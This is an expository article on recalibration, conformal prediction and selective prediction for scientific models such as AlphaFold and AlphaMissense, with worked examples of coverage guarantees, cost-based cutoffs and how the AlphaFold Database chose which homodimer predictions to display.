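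In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to recalibrating a model before finding out why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It was built at hospital A and is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals grade tissue samples differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading method, the original model will soon be better than a recalibrated one, even at B. They add that nobody has defined "local", which could mean a ward, a city or a continent, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

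This is a good argument for looking for the cause, which may also show where else a correction will apply. If the number of chains explains the failed transfer to the AlphaFold Database, a function fitted only on pairs might have worked there. But labelled cases are still needed, since only they can show that the model is miscalibrated or that the proposed explanation is right. One check isn't enough, because a change in the patients, the measurements or the model can alter the relation between score and success again.

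### What recalibration cannot add

Recalibrating with a function that never falls as the score rises can't reverse the order of any two cases. If ipTM ranks a bad complex above a good one, the recalibrated probability will do the same, or at best tie them. This kind of recalibration therefore can't help a laboratory find better candidates in a list, but it can help estimate how many of the top 20 will be good.

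Recalibration can also make a cutoff chosen on the old scale work less well. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted an answer if its stated probability was at least 50% and otherwise passed it on for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks lowered many scores to below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

Fitting separate functions for different groups is a partial exception. If pairs of chains succeed more often than larger complexes with the same ipTM, separate functions would give the pairs higher probabilities and move them up a combined list. The order would improve because separate functions take account of the number of chains, which a single function ignores. Each group would need its own labelled cases.

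## Can an error rate be guaranteed for each case?

Recalibration guarantees nothing about the next case, because the fitted function may be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each output a range of values or a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the truth at a rate the user chooses in advance. The guarantee holds for any prediction system, even a bad one. But the rate is an average over many cases, and no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions.

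### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that the system did not train on.
2. Compute an error score for each case, larger for worse predictions. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the truth.
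3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose error score would be at most q. For a numerical prediction, this gives a range from q below the prediction to q above it.

Suppose a biologist has 19 proteins with measured structures and compares the average pLDDT of each with its true lDDT. The (invented) differences, in order of size, are

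0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 6.0, 6.8, 7.5, 8.9, 11.2, 19.0

For a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest difference is 11.2, so a new protein with an average pLDDT of 82 gets a range from 70.8 to 93.2 for its true lDDT.

The formula uses n + 1 to include the new protein. If the new protein is the same sort of protein as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The range contains the true value if the error takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

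A 95% target would need the 19th difference, so the range would extend 19.0 points either way. A 99% target would need a 20th difference, which doesn't exist, so the range would include every possible value. A limited range at 99% requires at least 99 labelled cases.

Statisticians call the share of cases in which the range or set contains the truth its coverage. If C(x) is the range or set for a new case with input x and true answer y, the guarantee is

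1 − α ≤ P(y is in C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. With 19 proteins and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 95%.

The same steps work for a classifier, where the error score can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. If q is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the classifier gives a skin image 60% for a harmless mole, 25% for melanoma and 10% for a wart, the set is "harmless mole or melanoma".

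The classifier's probabilities don't need to be accurate for any of this. Poor scores lead to large sets. If the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of labels just large enough to reach the target.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally probable. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this condition. The condition fails if a biologist calibrates on all kinds of proteins but then uses the ranges only for proteins with few known relatives, because the new errors will tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors.

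### What the guarantee averages over

Suppose the ranges contain the true value for 98% of cases in an easy two-thirds of the population and 74% of cases in the hard third. Overall coverage is (2/3 × 98%) + (1/3 × 74%) = 90%, as promised. But the error rate in the hard third is 26% instead of 10%. If users can't tell whether a case is in the hard third, they have the same problem that Curry raised about AlphaFold 2.

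*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) applied conformal prediction to a public collection of skin images. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for harmless moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled cases a user might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that a hospital has only one set, and an unlucky set can give poor coverage for as long as the hospital uses it. With 19 cases and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

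*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for how far above the desired coverage to set the target. With 1,000 cases, a user who sets the target at 93.4% has at least a 90% chance that the particular set they collected will give true coverage of 90% or more.

### Why no method can cover every case equally

A patient would like the stated rate to hold for people exactly like them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall, if they are right often enough for older patients. Vovk proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the rate for every possible input and still give useful ranges.

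The reason is that the past data may contain nobody exactly like the new patient. If the input includes a finely measured quantity, such as the level of a substance in the blood, no two patients are likely to have identical values. Imagine two worlds that are the same except that patients with values very close to the new patient's have completely different outcomes in the second. If that range of values is small enough, the past data will almost certainly include none of those patients, so the data will look the same in both worlds.

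A method given the same data in both worlds must return the same range. To be right 90% of the time in both, that range must usually include the outcomes from both. The outcomes in the second world could be anything, so the range must usually include every possible outcome. For numerical outcomes, Vovk shows that a method with this 90% guarantee must give an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time. For labels, the predicted set must include each possible label at least 90% of the time, so with ten possible labels it contains at least nine on average.

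Added assumptions can make it possible to guarantee an error rate for each case. If outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, for example, results from patients with similar values help predict a new patient's outcome. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which the data may not be able to confirm.

Barber and colleagues also examined a compromise, in which ranges must have 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A simple way to meet this requirement is to use ranges with 99.5% overall coverage. Even if all the errors, 0.5% of the population, fell within one subgroup of 10%, its error rate would be 5%. But these ranges are extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet the requirement with substantially narrower ranges without making assumptions.

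Deciding beforehand which groups matter is more practical. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several versions of this idea that partly avoid the impossibility result.

### Separate guarantees for groups

If the groups are known, the user can run the procedure separately in each one. In the example with 98% and 74% coverage, this would narrow the ranges in the easy group and widen them in the hard group so that both had about 90% coverage. Each group needs its own labelled cases. Two sexes, four age bands and three hospitals make 24 groups, which would take 24,000 cases at 1,000 per group.

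The user must also be able to tell which group a new case belongs to. This is easy for age, but a dermatologist can't sort images by true diagnosis before making the diagnosis. To avoid this problem, Angelopoulos and Bates describe computing one cutoff from past melanomas and another from past moles, then testing each possible label against its own cutoff. At a 95% target, at least 95% of melanomas will then have "melanoma" in their sets, but more harmless moles will have it too, unless the classifier separates the two well.

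*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested group-wise repairs on predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The ordinary ranges met their coverage target overall but fell short for high-risk patients, including carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The researchers computed separate ranges for groups with unusually large errors and pooled data for groups with few patients. This restored at least the target coverage in nearly all the high-risk groups, but failed for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 labelled cases, and for some rare combinations of risk factors. With fewer than 19 cases, a method that makes no assumptions can't guarantee 95% coverage, even if it bases the range on the largest past error.

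### Ranges that widen on hard cases

Split conformal prediction in its simplest form gives every protein a range of the same width. If the system also produces an estimate u(x) of its own uncertainty, the user can divide each past error by it:

error score = |y − f(x)| / u(x)

where f(x) is the prediction. After finding q in the usual way, the user gives the new case a range of f(x) ± q × u(x).

u(x) could be the standard deviation of lDDT, calculated from AlphaFold's probabilities for the lDDT bins. Residues A and B in the earlier example both had a pLDDT of 80, but their standard deviations were 11.6 and 26.0. If q were 1.5, residue A would get a range from about 63 to 97 and residue B a range from 41 to 100, the top of the scale. The labelled cases would have to come from many proteins, because errors in the same protein tend to be correlated, so a thousand residues from five proteins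 contain far less information than a thousand from different proteins.

Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer another approach, in which the system learns to predict a low and a high value, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The conformal step then moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount. If the predicted values are 60 and 85 and past cases show that such ranges need 4 more points on each side, the final range is 56 to 89.

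Both approaches keep the overall guarantee and need no more labelled cases than the simple version. They spread the errors more evenly when the uncertainty estimate is better at identifying hard cases. A confident error, such as one of AlphaFold 2's implausible helices, would get a narrow range in the wrong place. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for cases with small sets and cases with large ones. If sets with one label contain the correct answer 80% of the time and larger sets 97%, the system is overconfident on the cases that look easiest.

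A prediction set can have good coverage and still not be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images against several experts' labels. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Controlling a different error rate

A biologist may care less about a range for the whole protein than about how many badly placed residues get through a pLDDT cutoff. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to errors of this kind. The user defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, which must never rise as the cutoff becomes stricter. They then choose the most lenient cutoff for which

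average loss on the n labelled cases ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

The last term corrects for a small sample. With 1,000 cases and a target of 10%, the average loss must be at most 9.91%.

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, used this method to set a pLDDT cutoff for AlphaFold 2 on CASP14 proteins. They set the cutoff with 10 of their 38 proteins and tested it on the rest. The loss was the share of a protein's residues that were accepted but more than 3 Å out of place. At a target of 5%, the highest average loss the formula allows on the 10 proteins is 0.05 − 0.95/10 = −0.045. An average loss can't be negative, so the method withheld every residue. To accept any, it would have needed at least 19 proteins for setting the cutoff.

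Bashari and colleagues supplemented the ten proteins with 1,000 related sequences for which AlphaFold 2's errors could only be estimated. They used the cutoff from the combined data unless it was more lenient than the cutoff from the ten proteins alone at a 10% target. This keeps the average loss below 10% even if the added data are misleading. On T1029, the NMR protein with the faulty measured structure, the new cutoff withheld 85.6% of the residues, and the loss was about 7%.

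That 7% is a share of all the residues in the protein. Only 14.4% of them, about 18 of 125, passed the cutoff, so roughly half of the accepted residues counted as wrong. Bashari and colleagues seem to have compared the prediction with the original structure, so many of these errors may be in the measurement rather than the prediction. A conformal guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and can't reveal errors in them.

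The error rate among accepted outputs is harder to control, because a stricter cutoff can raise it by removing a larger share of the good outputs than of the bad ones. Learn Then Test, a related method, tests a planned sequence of cutoffs on the labelled cases and limits the chance of approving one whose error rate is too high.

Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues (2025), in *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees*, controlled such a rate in searches for proteins with the same function. Their search program gave nearly all pairs of proteins a similarity score between 0.9995 and 1, which is hard for a biologist to interpret. They chose a cutoff at which 10% of the matches would be false on average. The rate stayed close to 10% over 100 random divisions of the data, but only about 25% of the true matches scored above the cutoff.

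They then applied the cutoff to a bacterium with an artificially minimal set of genes, and 39.6% of its genes of unknown function got a match. The 10% error rate may not hold for these matches. The genes were of unknown function because standard searches had found nothing similar, so they were probably harder cases than the well-studied proteins used to set the cutoff.

The definition of the rate matters even when a method meets its target. *GoCo* (Wang, Shao and Liu, 2026) selects which predicted functions to release for each gene, with a 10% limit on the average share of a gene's released functions that have no support in a reference database. In one dataset, 2,470 pairs of genes and functions had exactly the same score, so a simple cutoff had to accept all of them or none. Accepting them would have raised the average error from 9.2% to 14.0%. *GoCo* uses a trained model to rank the tied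 pairs so that some can be accepted. With this ranking and better use of the links between functions, it released 6% to 18% more supported functions than an earlier method on four datasets. Its average errors on genes held out for testing were 9.4% to 9.8%.

However, genes with no released labels counted as having no error, and only about 8% to 12% of genes got any labels. The 9.4% average over all genes therefore implies that around 80% or more of the labels lacked support for a typical gene that got any. Some of those labels may be correct, since the reference is incomplete. Still, a biologist would be badly misled by reading "10% error" as the chance that a released label was wrong.

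### When the new cases are different

All these methods can fail to meet their targets when the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. Boger and colleagues chose a cutoff intended to miss 1% of related proteins in one database, then used it to narrow a search for similar structures among 2.3 million AlphaFold predictions. The cutoff missed 18% of the strong matches on average and 71% for the worst query.

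A user who knows how the mix of cases has changed can correct for it by weighting the labelled cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half the MRI scans used to calibrate a system came from infants, but only 5% of the hospital's patients are infants. Each infant scan therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult scan a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. With these unequal weights, 1,000 scans give a result only about as stable as 550 equally weighted scans would. The correction also assumes that an infant or adult with a given scan is as likely to have the disease as before. These weights don't correct for a different scanner or a different definition of the disease.

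When the data change gradually, as weather data do, the user can give recent cases more weight. The loss of coverage then has an upper limit, but that limit depends on how much the data have changed, which nobody knows exactly.

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* shows that correcting for a change in patients can fall short. The researchers sorted pancreatic cancers into two subtypes and applied their system to a different group of patients. Four conformal methods, including one that weighted the cases to correct for the change, reached 78% to 85% coverage against a target of 95%. The best of the four gave every patient exactly one subtype, so its 85% coverage was the same as the classifier's accuracy. To reach 95%, it would have had to name both subtypes for some patients.

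Labelled cases from the new setting are a more dependable remedy, as they are for recalibration. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* took 2,000 images from an outside collection, recomputed the cutoffs on half of them and tested on the other half. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, and the small shortfall at 95% could be due to chance. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the images received sets with two or more cell types, and the researchers would send those images to a pathologist. No image from the original collection had received such a set. Good coverage was expected because both halves came from the same collection, and another laboratory would need its own labelled images.

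## Where should the line between accepting and checking be drawn?

Even when a method guarantees a 10% error rate, someone still has to decide whether 10% is good enough, and which outputs to use as they are and which to check. People usually set a cutoff on the confidence estimate, so that the system answers only the cases that reach it and leaves the rest to be checked. Computer scientists call this selective prediction.

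Two quantities describe any cutoff, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out. One is the share of cases accepted. The other is the error rate among the accepted cases, or selective risk. A stricter cutoff accepts fewer cases and, if the score is any good, usually leaves a lower error rate among them. Plotting the error rate against the share accepted for every possible cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve. (Researchers call the share accepted "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of a conformal range.)

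A missed error is a bad output that gets no flag, and a false alarm is a good output that gets one. Moving the cutoff usually reduces one and increases the other.

### Nine domains of one protein

The nine domains of the RNA polymerase from CASP14, target T1044, are a small example. Jumper and colleagues list the pLDDT and GDT_TS of AlphaFold 2's original prediction for each domain, made before the team intervened. The table sorts the domains by pLDDT and counts a GDT_TS below 70 as an error. Its last column gives the error rate from accepting the domain in that row and all those above it.

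| Domain | pLDDT | GDT_TS | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1037 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| T1041 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| T1035 | 81.7 | 92.6 | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| T1031 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| T1042 | 79.7 | 62.1 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| T1039 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| T1040 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| T1033 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| T1043 | 37.5 | 16.6 | 4 of 9 (44%) |

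Four domains had accuracy scores below 70. A pLDDT cutoff of 70 flags only two of them, T1033 and T1043, so it misses two errors but raises no false alarms. A cutoff of 80 flags all four but also flags T1039, which was acceptable. No cutoff avoids both kinds of mistake, because T1039's pLDDT falls between those of two bad domains.

Nine domains from a single protein are far too few to set a general cutoff. The two scores are also on different scales, so a pLDDT of 70 does not necessarily correspond to a GDT_TS of 70.

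The cutoff also depends on how the user ran the system. Jumper and colleagues also predicted the full chain and cut the same nine domains out of the result. Seven of them now had a GDT_TS above 80, but the highest pLDDT was 78.8, so a cutoff of 80 would have flagged all nine. A cutoff of 60 would have flagged only the two bad ones. Jumper and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of pLDDT values directly, because in a full chain the score also reflects errors in the distances between domains. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a similar problem with images of cervical cells. The researchers fitted a separate temperature in each of five rounds of testing, and pooling the confidence scores from all five could change the measured performance appreciably.

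### Comparing whole curves

Researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve to compare two confidence scores without choosing a cutoff. For the nine domains, this area is roughly the average of the error rates in the last column, which is 0.16. A perfect ranking would give 0.14, and a score unrelated to quality would give 0.44 on average.

A more lenient cutoff can lower the error rate among accepted cases. Here, the rate falls from 20% to 17% when T1039 is also accepted. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) therefore also reports the generalized risk, which is the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. For the nine domains, this share rises from 0 to 4/9 as the cutoff becomes more lenient, and it never falls.

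*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies selective prediction for rare diseases, gives a formula for the area under this second curve:

area = p(1 − p)(1 − A) + (1 − p)²/2

Here p is the share of outputs that are good, and A is the chance that a good output scores higher than a bad one. In the nine-domain example, p is 5/9. The good domain has the higher pLDDT in 19 of the 20 pairs of one good and one bad domain, so A is 0.95 and the area is 0.11. If two scores are compared on the same predictions, p is the same for both, and the area adds no information beyond A.

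A score with a better area under the curve won't necessarily do better at the cutoff people use. In one of that paper's tests, on linking names in text to database entries, one score had the better area, but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen cutoff. Neither difference was statistically clear.

Another way is to set a target error rate for accepted answers and use labelled cases to find a cutoff that meets it, as Learn Then Test does. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses a method of this kind for programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. The user still needs a reason for choosing a particular rate.

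### The cost rule

In the nine-domain example, raising the cutoff from 70 to 80 adds three checks and catches two more errors. That is worth doing if missing those two errors would be worse than doing the three extra checks.

The same reasoning works for a single output. Let p be its chance of being wrong, c the cost of checking it and L the cost of an error that nobody detects. Assume that a check always finds the error. Accepting the output costs p × L on average, and checking it costs c whether or not it is wrong. Checking is therefore cheaper when

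p > c / L

If a check takes one day of work and an undetected error wastes 20 days, any prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking.

The rule requires a probability, and pLDDT is not one, but the error rates that Terwilliger and colleagues measured against crystal structures can serve as one. They count a residue as wrong if its alpha carbon is more than 2 Å out of place. Their pLDDT bands divide at 90, 80 and 70, so they differ from the colour bands in the AlphaFold Database.

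| Cost of an undetected error | Check if chance of error exceeds | pLDDT above 90 (10% wrong) | 80 to 90 (22%) | 70 to 80 (33%) | Below 70 (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 checks | 50% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Check |
| 4 checks | 25% | Accept | Accept | Check | Check |
| 20 checks | 5% | Check | Check | Check | Check |

The right cutoff rises from 70 to 80 and then above the highest cutoff in the table, although the predictions and their scores stay the same. Comparing distantly related proteins belongs near the top of the table because it tolerates errors of about 1 Å, while fitting a drug into a binding site belongs near the bottom.

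The rule also shows how much a flag helps. About 130 of every 1,000 residues in that sample were wrong. If an undetected error is as bad as having to do four checks, accepting everything gives a loss equal to 520 checks, and the best cutoff reduces this only to 472 because so few residues scored below 80. If an undetected error is as bad as 20 checks, checking everything reduces the loss from 2,600 to 1,000, and using the bands to choose which residues to check doesn't reduce it further.

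The calculation is rougher in practice than it looks in the table. The top band includes residues scoring 91 and residues scoring 98, and some of those scoring 98 may well have a chance of error below the 5% threshold. The assumption that checks find every error is also generous. If a check finds only 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 25% to 25/0.8, or about 31%.

Chemists don't check residues one at a time either, because one crystal structure can check a whole binding site. Suppose a site has ten residues, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 65%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably lower, but it could easily exceed 25% even when no single residue's chance does. A chemist should therefore apply the rule to the whole site. For contacts between proteins, the probabilities that Sagadinov and colleagues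 derived from ipTM already apply to the whole interface.

### Labelling, withholding and handing over

When an output falls below the line, its provider can show it with a warning, withhold it, or hand the case to a person.

For single proteins, AlphaFold's developers chose to label low-confidence predictions rather than withhold them. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues expected high confidence in the domains and low confidence in the linkers, so they argued that predictions of full chains are useful in practice only if the confidence measure is well calibrated and varies along the chain. Withholding every protein with a low-confidence stretch would discard good domains. Labels also let each user choose a cutoff that suits their needs. But a label protects only people who notice and understand it.

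Withholding protects careless users too, but it imposes one cutoff on everybody. It also changes the cost of a false alarm. A needless warning costs the user a check, whereas needless withholding costs them a good prediction that they may never know existed. If a correct prediction is worth V to the user and a wrong one does harm L, showing it pays on average when

p < V / (V + L)

where p is again the chance that it is wrong. If a wrong prediction does as much harm as a correct one does good, the provider should show anything more likely right than wrong. If it does four times as much harm, the chance of error should be below 20%.

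Handing a prediction over to a person makes sense only if the person can do better than the system. During CASP14, AlphaFold's own researchers took weekly turns reviewing its predictions. For T1044, their intervention brought all four bad domains above 70 and raised the average GDT_TS of the nine domains from 67.4 to 85.4. Jumper and colleagues point out that such interventions don't scale to large sets of proteins.

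The error rate among accepted cases also doesn't measure how well the person handles the rest. In the thyroid study, images that the system passed to a radiologist were counted as neither diagnosed nor correctly classified. Suppose a system accepts 80% of cases and gets 5% of those wrong, while the doctor gets 15% of the remaining, harder cases wrong. The combined error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. Clinical schemes of this kind have to be judged on that combined rate and on whether there are enough doctors to take the cases.

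### How the AlphaFold Database chose which pairs to show

In March 2026 the AlphaFold Database added its first large set of complexes, and this time its operators kept most of the predictions off the website. The set consists of homodimers, which are pairs of identical protein chains. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that the site displays 1.7 million high-confidence homodimers, while about 18 million lower-confidence ones were to be available only as a list and a bulk download. *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures* (Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 23.4 million predicted homodimers, which would mean that about 7% qualified for display and nearly 22 million were left off the site.

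Han and colleagues set the cutoffs by testing AlphaFold-Multimer on 1,968 homodimers from the Protein Data Bank, all released after the model's training data ended, and 2,211 proteins whose measured structures contained a single chain. They had the model predict every protein as a pair and compared how well four scores separated the two groups. ipSAE, Dunbrack's alternative to ipTM, separated them best. Because ipSAE depends on which chain the calculation starts from, they used the lower of the two values.

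At an ipSAE cutoff of 0.6, 85.9% of the proteins that passed were real homodimers (the precision), and 65.5% of the real homodimers passed (the recall). In numbers, about 1,290 homodimers and 210 single-chain proteins got through, and about 680 homodimers did not. Han and colleagues chose the cutoff partly because other researchers had used it and partly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

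F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is 0.744 at the cutoff. F1 stayed fairly level up to 0.6 and dropped sharply above that. But F1 gives equal weight to showing a false pair and hiding a real one, so a cutoff based on it suits only users for whom the two errors are about equally harmful.

Two more conditions apply to the displayed pairs. Their average pLDDT must be at least 70, and no more than ten contacts between backbone atoms may be impossibly close. The website then labels the pairs by ipSAE:

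| ipSAE | Label on the website | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | Very high confidence | 972,625 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Confident | 438,879 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Low confidence | 342,738 |

The release therefore withholds some predictions and labels others. The wording is confusing because a pair labelled "low confidence" is among the 7% that passed, while the announcement uses "lower-confidence" for the millions that failed.

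The test behind the 86% checked whether a protein forms a pair with itself, not whether the predicted contact is in the right place, so the figure is not the chance that a displayed structure is correct. The figure also depends on the share of homodimers among the proteins tested. Nearly half of the test proteins were homodimers, while *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) cites an estimate of 20% to 45% for proteins in general. With 20% homodimers and the same pass rates, the precision would be about 63%. But the pass rates must have changed as well, because 36% of the test proteins passed the ipSAE cutoff and only 7% of the full set passed all three conditions. The precision among the 1.7 million could therefore be higher or lower than 86%.

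Narrowe and Elofsson's own test suggests that no cutoff on AlphaFold's scores would work very well for deciding whether a protein pairs with itself. They ran AlphaFold on 716 homodimers and 1,367 proteins that don't pair with themselves. A cutoff that let through only 1% of the non-pairing proteins found 22% of the real homodimers, compared with 81% in a similar test on pairs of different proteins. When the cutoff let through 5%, the figures were 59% and 86%. The false pairs with high scores tended to have relatives that do form assemblies of identical chains, so AlphaFold may be predicting what is typical of the family even for a protein that differs. ipSAE did no better than ipTM in this test. Dunbrack's original benchmark for ipSAE had used pairs of different proteins, 40 real and 70 random. Adding information about the relatives raised the share of homodimers found at the 1% level from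 27% to 36% on held-out proteins, though that gain could be due to chance.

### What users lose when weak predictions are hidden

The most direct loss is the real pairs that fail the cutoff, which included about a third of the known homodimers (pairs of identical chains) in Han and colleagues' test. These losses probably differ between groups of organisms. Proteins from bacteria and archaea passed more than three times as often as those from animals, plants and fungi. Han and colleagues attribute this to the second group's proteins being longer, more disordered and less likely to form homodimers. Only the last of these reasons means that there was no real pair to find.

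A middling ipTM score may also mean that a prediction included the right chains but too few of them, and a biologist who sees one can try again with more copies. *High-Throughput Prediction of Protein–Protein Interactions Uncovers Hidden Molecular Networks* modelled 135 proteins as pairs, though they are known to form assemblies of three or more identical chains, and the ipTM was often around 0.6. By comparison, 72% of 408 known homodimers scored at least 0.8.

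The database has examples of weak models that improved with a better input. A protein from a slime mould (database code Q55DI5) had an average pLDDT of only 51 as a single chain, with its sheets in fragments. Modelled as a pair, it scored 86, because each chain supplies part of the other's fold. The database had already shown the single-chain model in low-confidence colours, so users could see that something was wrong. A gene regulator from the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* also improved when modelled as a pair, from 56 to 85, but its ipSAE was 0.63, possibly because the model didn't include the DNA that the protein binds, and a slightly stricter ipSAE cutoff would have kept the improved version off the site.

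Han and colleagues justify the bulk download by saying it supports large-scale analysis "while reducing the risk of over-interpretation in routine biological use". This is a reasonable compromise. The files include the interface scores, so a specialist can apply a different cutoff without recreating the data, which EMBL estimates would take around 17 million GPU hours. A biologist who looks up one protein on the website benefits much less, because they can't easily distinguish a pair that scored 0.59 from one that scored zero unless they also search the list.

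The operators were even more cautious with pairs of different proteins. About 57,000 of 7.6 million met the same conditions, but the conditions seemed to favour chains of similar length and sequence, which are the pairs most like homodimers. Han and colleagues held these predictions back until they could set better cutoffs. In September 2026 the database added pairs of different proteins from viruses. For *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues first tested their procedure on viral proteins with known answers, then predicted about 1.7 million pairs. Around 8,000 can be browsed, and the full set is again a bulk download. Such a small share is to be expected, because they tried every protein in each virus with every other, and most of those pairs probably never bind.

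## What happened when per-case scores were used in medicine?

The AlphaFold Database's cutoffs determine which structures a biologist sees. In medicine, a cutoff can change a patient's diagnosis or the number of doctors who look at a scan. Many medical scores estimate the chance of disease instead of the error in an output, but for a yes-or-no question the two are closely related. When a well-calibrated system gives a 95% chance of disease, a doctor who takes that as a yes will be wrong about 5% of the time.

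### AlphaMissense's three labels

A missense variant is a change to one letter of a gene that replaces one amino acid in the protein. Some cause disease and many are harmless, but laboratories often can't tell which. They classify those variants as uncertain, and doctors can't use an uncertain variant to guide treatment. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories share their classifications, are listed as uncertain, according to *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026).

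AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind developed from AlphaFold and released in 2023, scores each missense variant from 0 to 1. Its developers fitted a logistic regression to ClinVar variants to convert the raw output into a probability, as in Platt scaling. According to EMBL-EBI, about 8 in 10 variants with a score of 0.8 should be pathogenic, meaning that they cause disease. The developers labelled variants scoring up to 0.34 "likely benign", those above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", and those in between ambiguous. They chose the cutoffs so that 90% of "likely benign" labels and 90% of "likely pathogenic" labels would be correct.

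Like the precision figure for homodimers, that 90% depends on how common pathogenic variants are among the cases. Suppose half the variants in a test set are pathogenic, and 90% of those labelled "likely pathogenic" are. The label then multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by nine. In a group where 10% of variants are pathogenic, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same label would be right only half the time.

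### From labels to points

Clinical geneticists classify a variant by combining its computational score with other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms, the variant's frequency in the population, laboratory experiments, and whether relatives with the variant also have the disease. The American guidelines for doing this used to count computational scores only as the weakest kind of evidence. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) helped to change this with *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, in which they measured how much evidence each range of scores provides.

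*Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* applies the same kind of calibration to AlphaMissense. Researchers take variants with known classifications, estimate the share that are pathogenic around each score, and adjust for how common pathogenic variants are in general. They convert the result into a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the score changes the odds that a variant is pathogenic. The original version of the system assumes that 10% of variants are pathogenic before any evidence comes in, and it gives the strongest grade of evidence a ratio of 350. On the guidelines' points scale, that grade is worth eight points, so

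new odds = old odds × 350^(points/8)

Each point roughly doubles the odds that a variant is pathogenic. Starting from 10%, one point raises the chance to 19%, two points to 32% and four points to 68%. The guidelines require 90% for "likely pathogenic", which takes six points. AlphaMissense can supply at most four, so even its highest scores need support from other evidence.

The table compares the developers' labels with the calibrated ranges used in the genetic study *Integrated in silico assessment of the regulatory and structural consequences*.

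| AlphaMissense score | Developers' label | Points of clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.070 or below | Likely benign | −3 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | Likely benign | −2 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | Likely benign | −1 |
| 0.170 to 0.34 | Likely benign | 0 |
| 0.34 to 0.564 | Ambiguous | 0 |
| 0.564 to 0.791 | Likely pathogenic | 0 |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | Likely pathogenic | +1 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | Likely pathogenic | +2 |
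| 0.972 to 0.989 | Likely pathogenic | +3 |
| 0.990 or above | Likely pathogenic | +4 |

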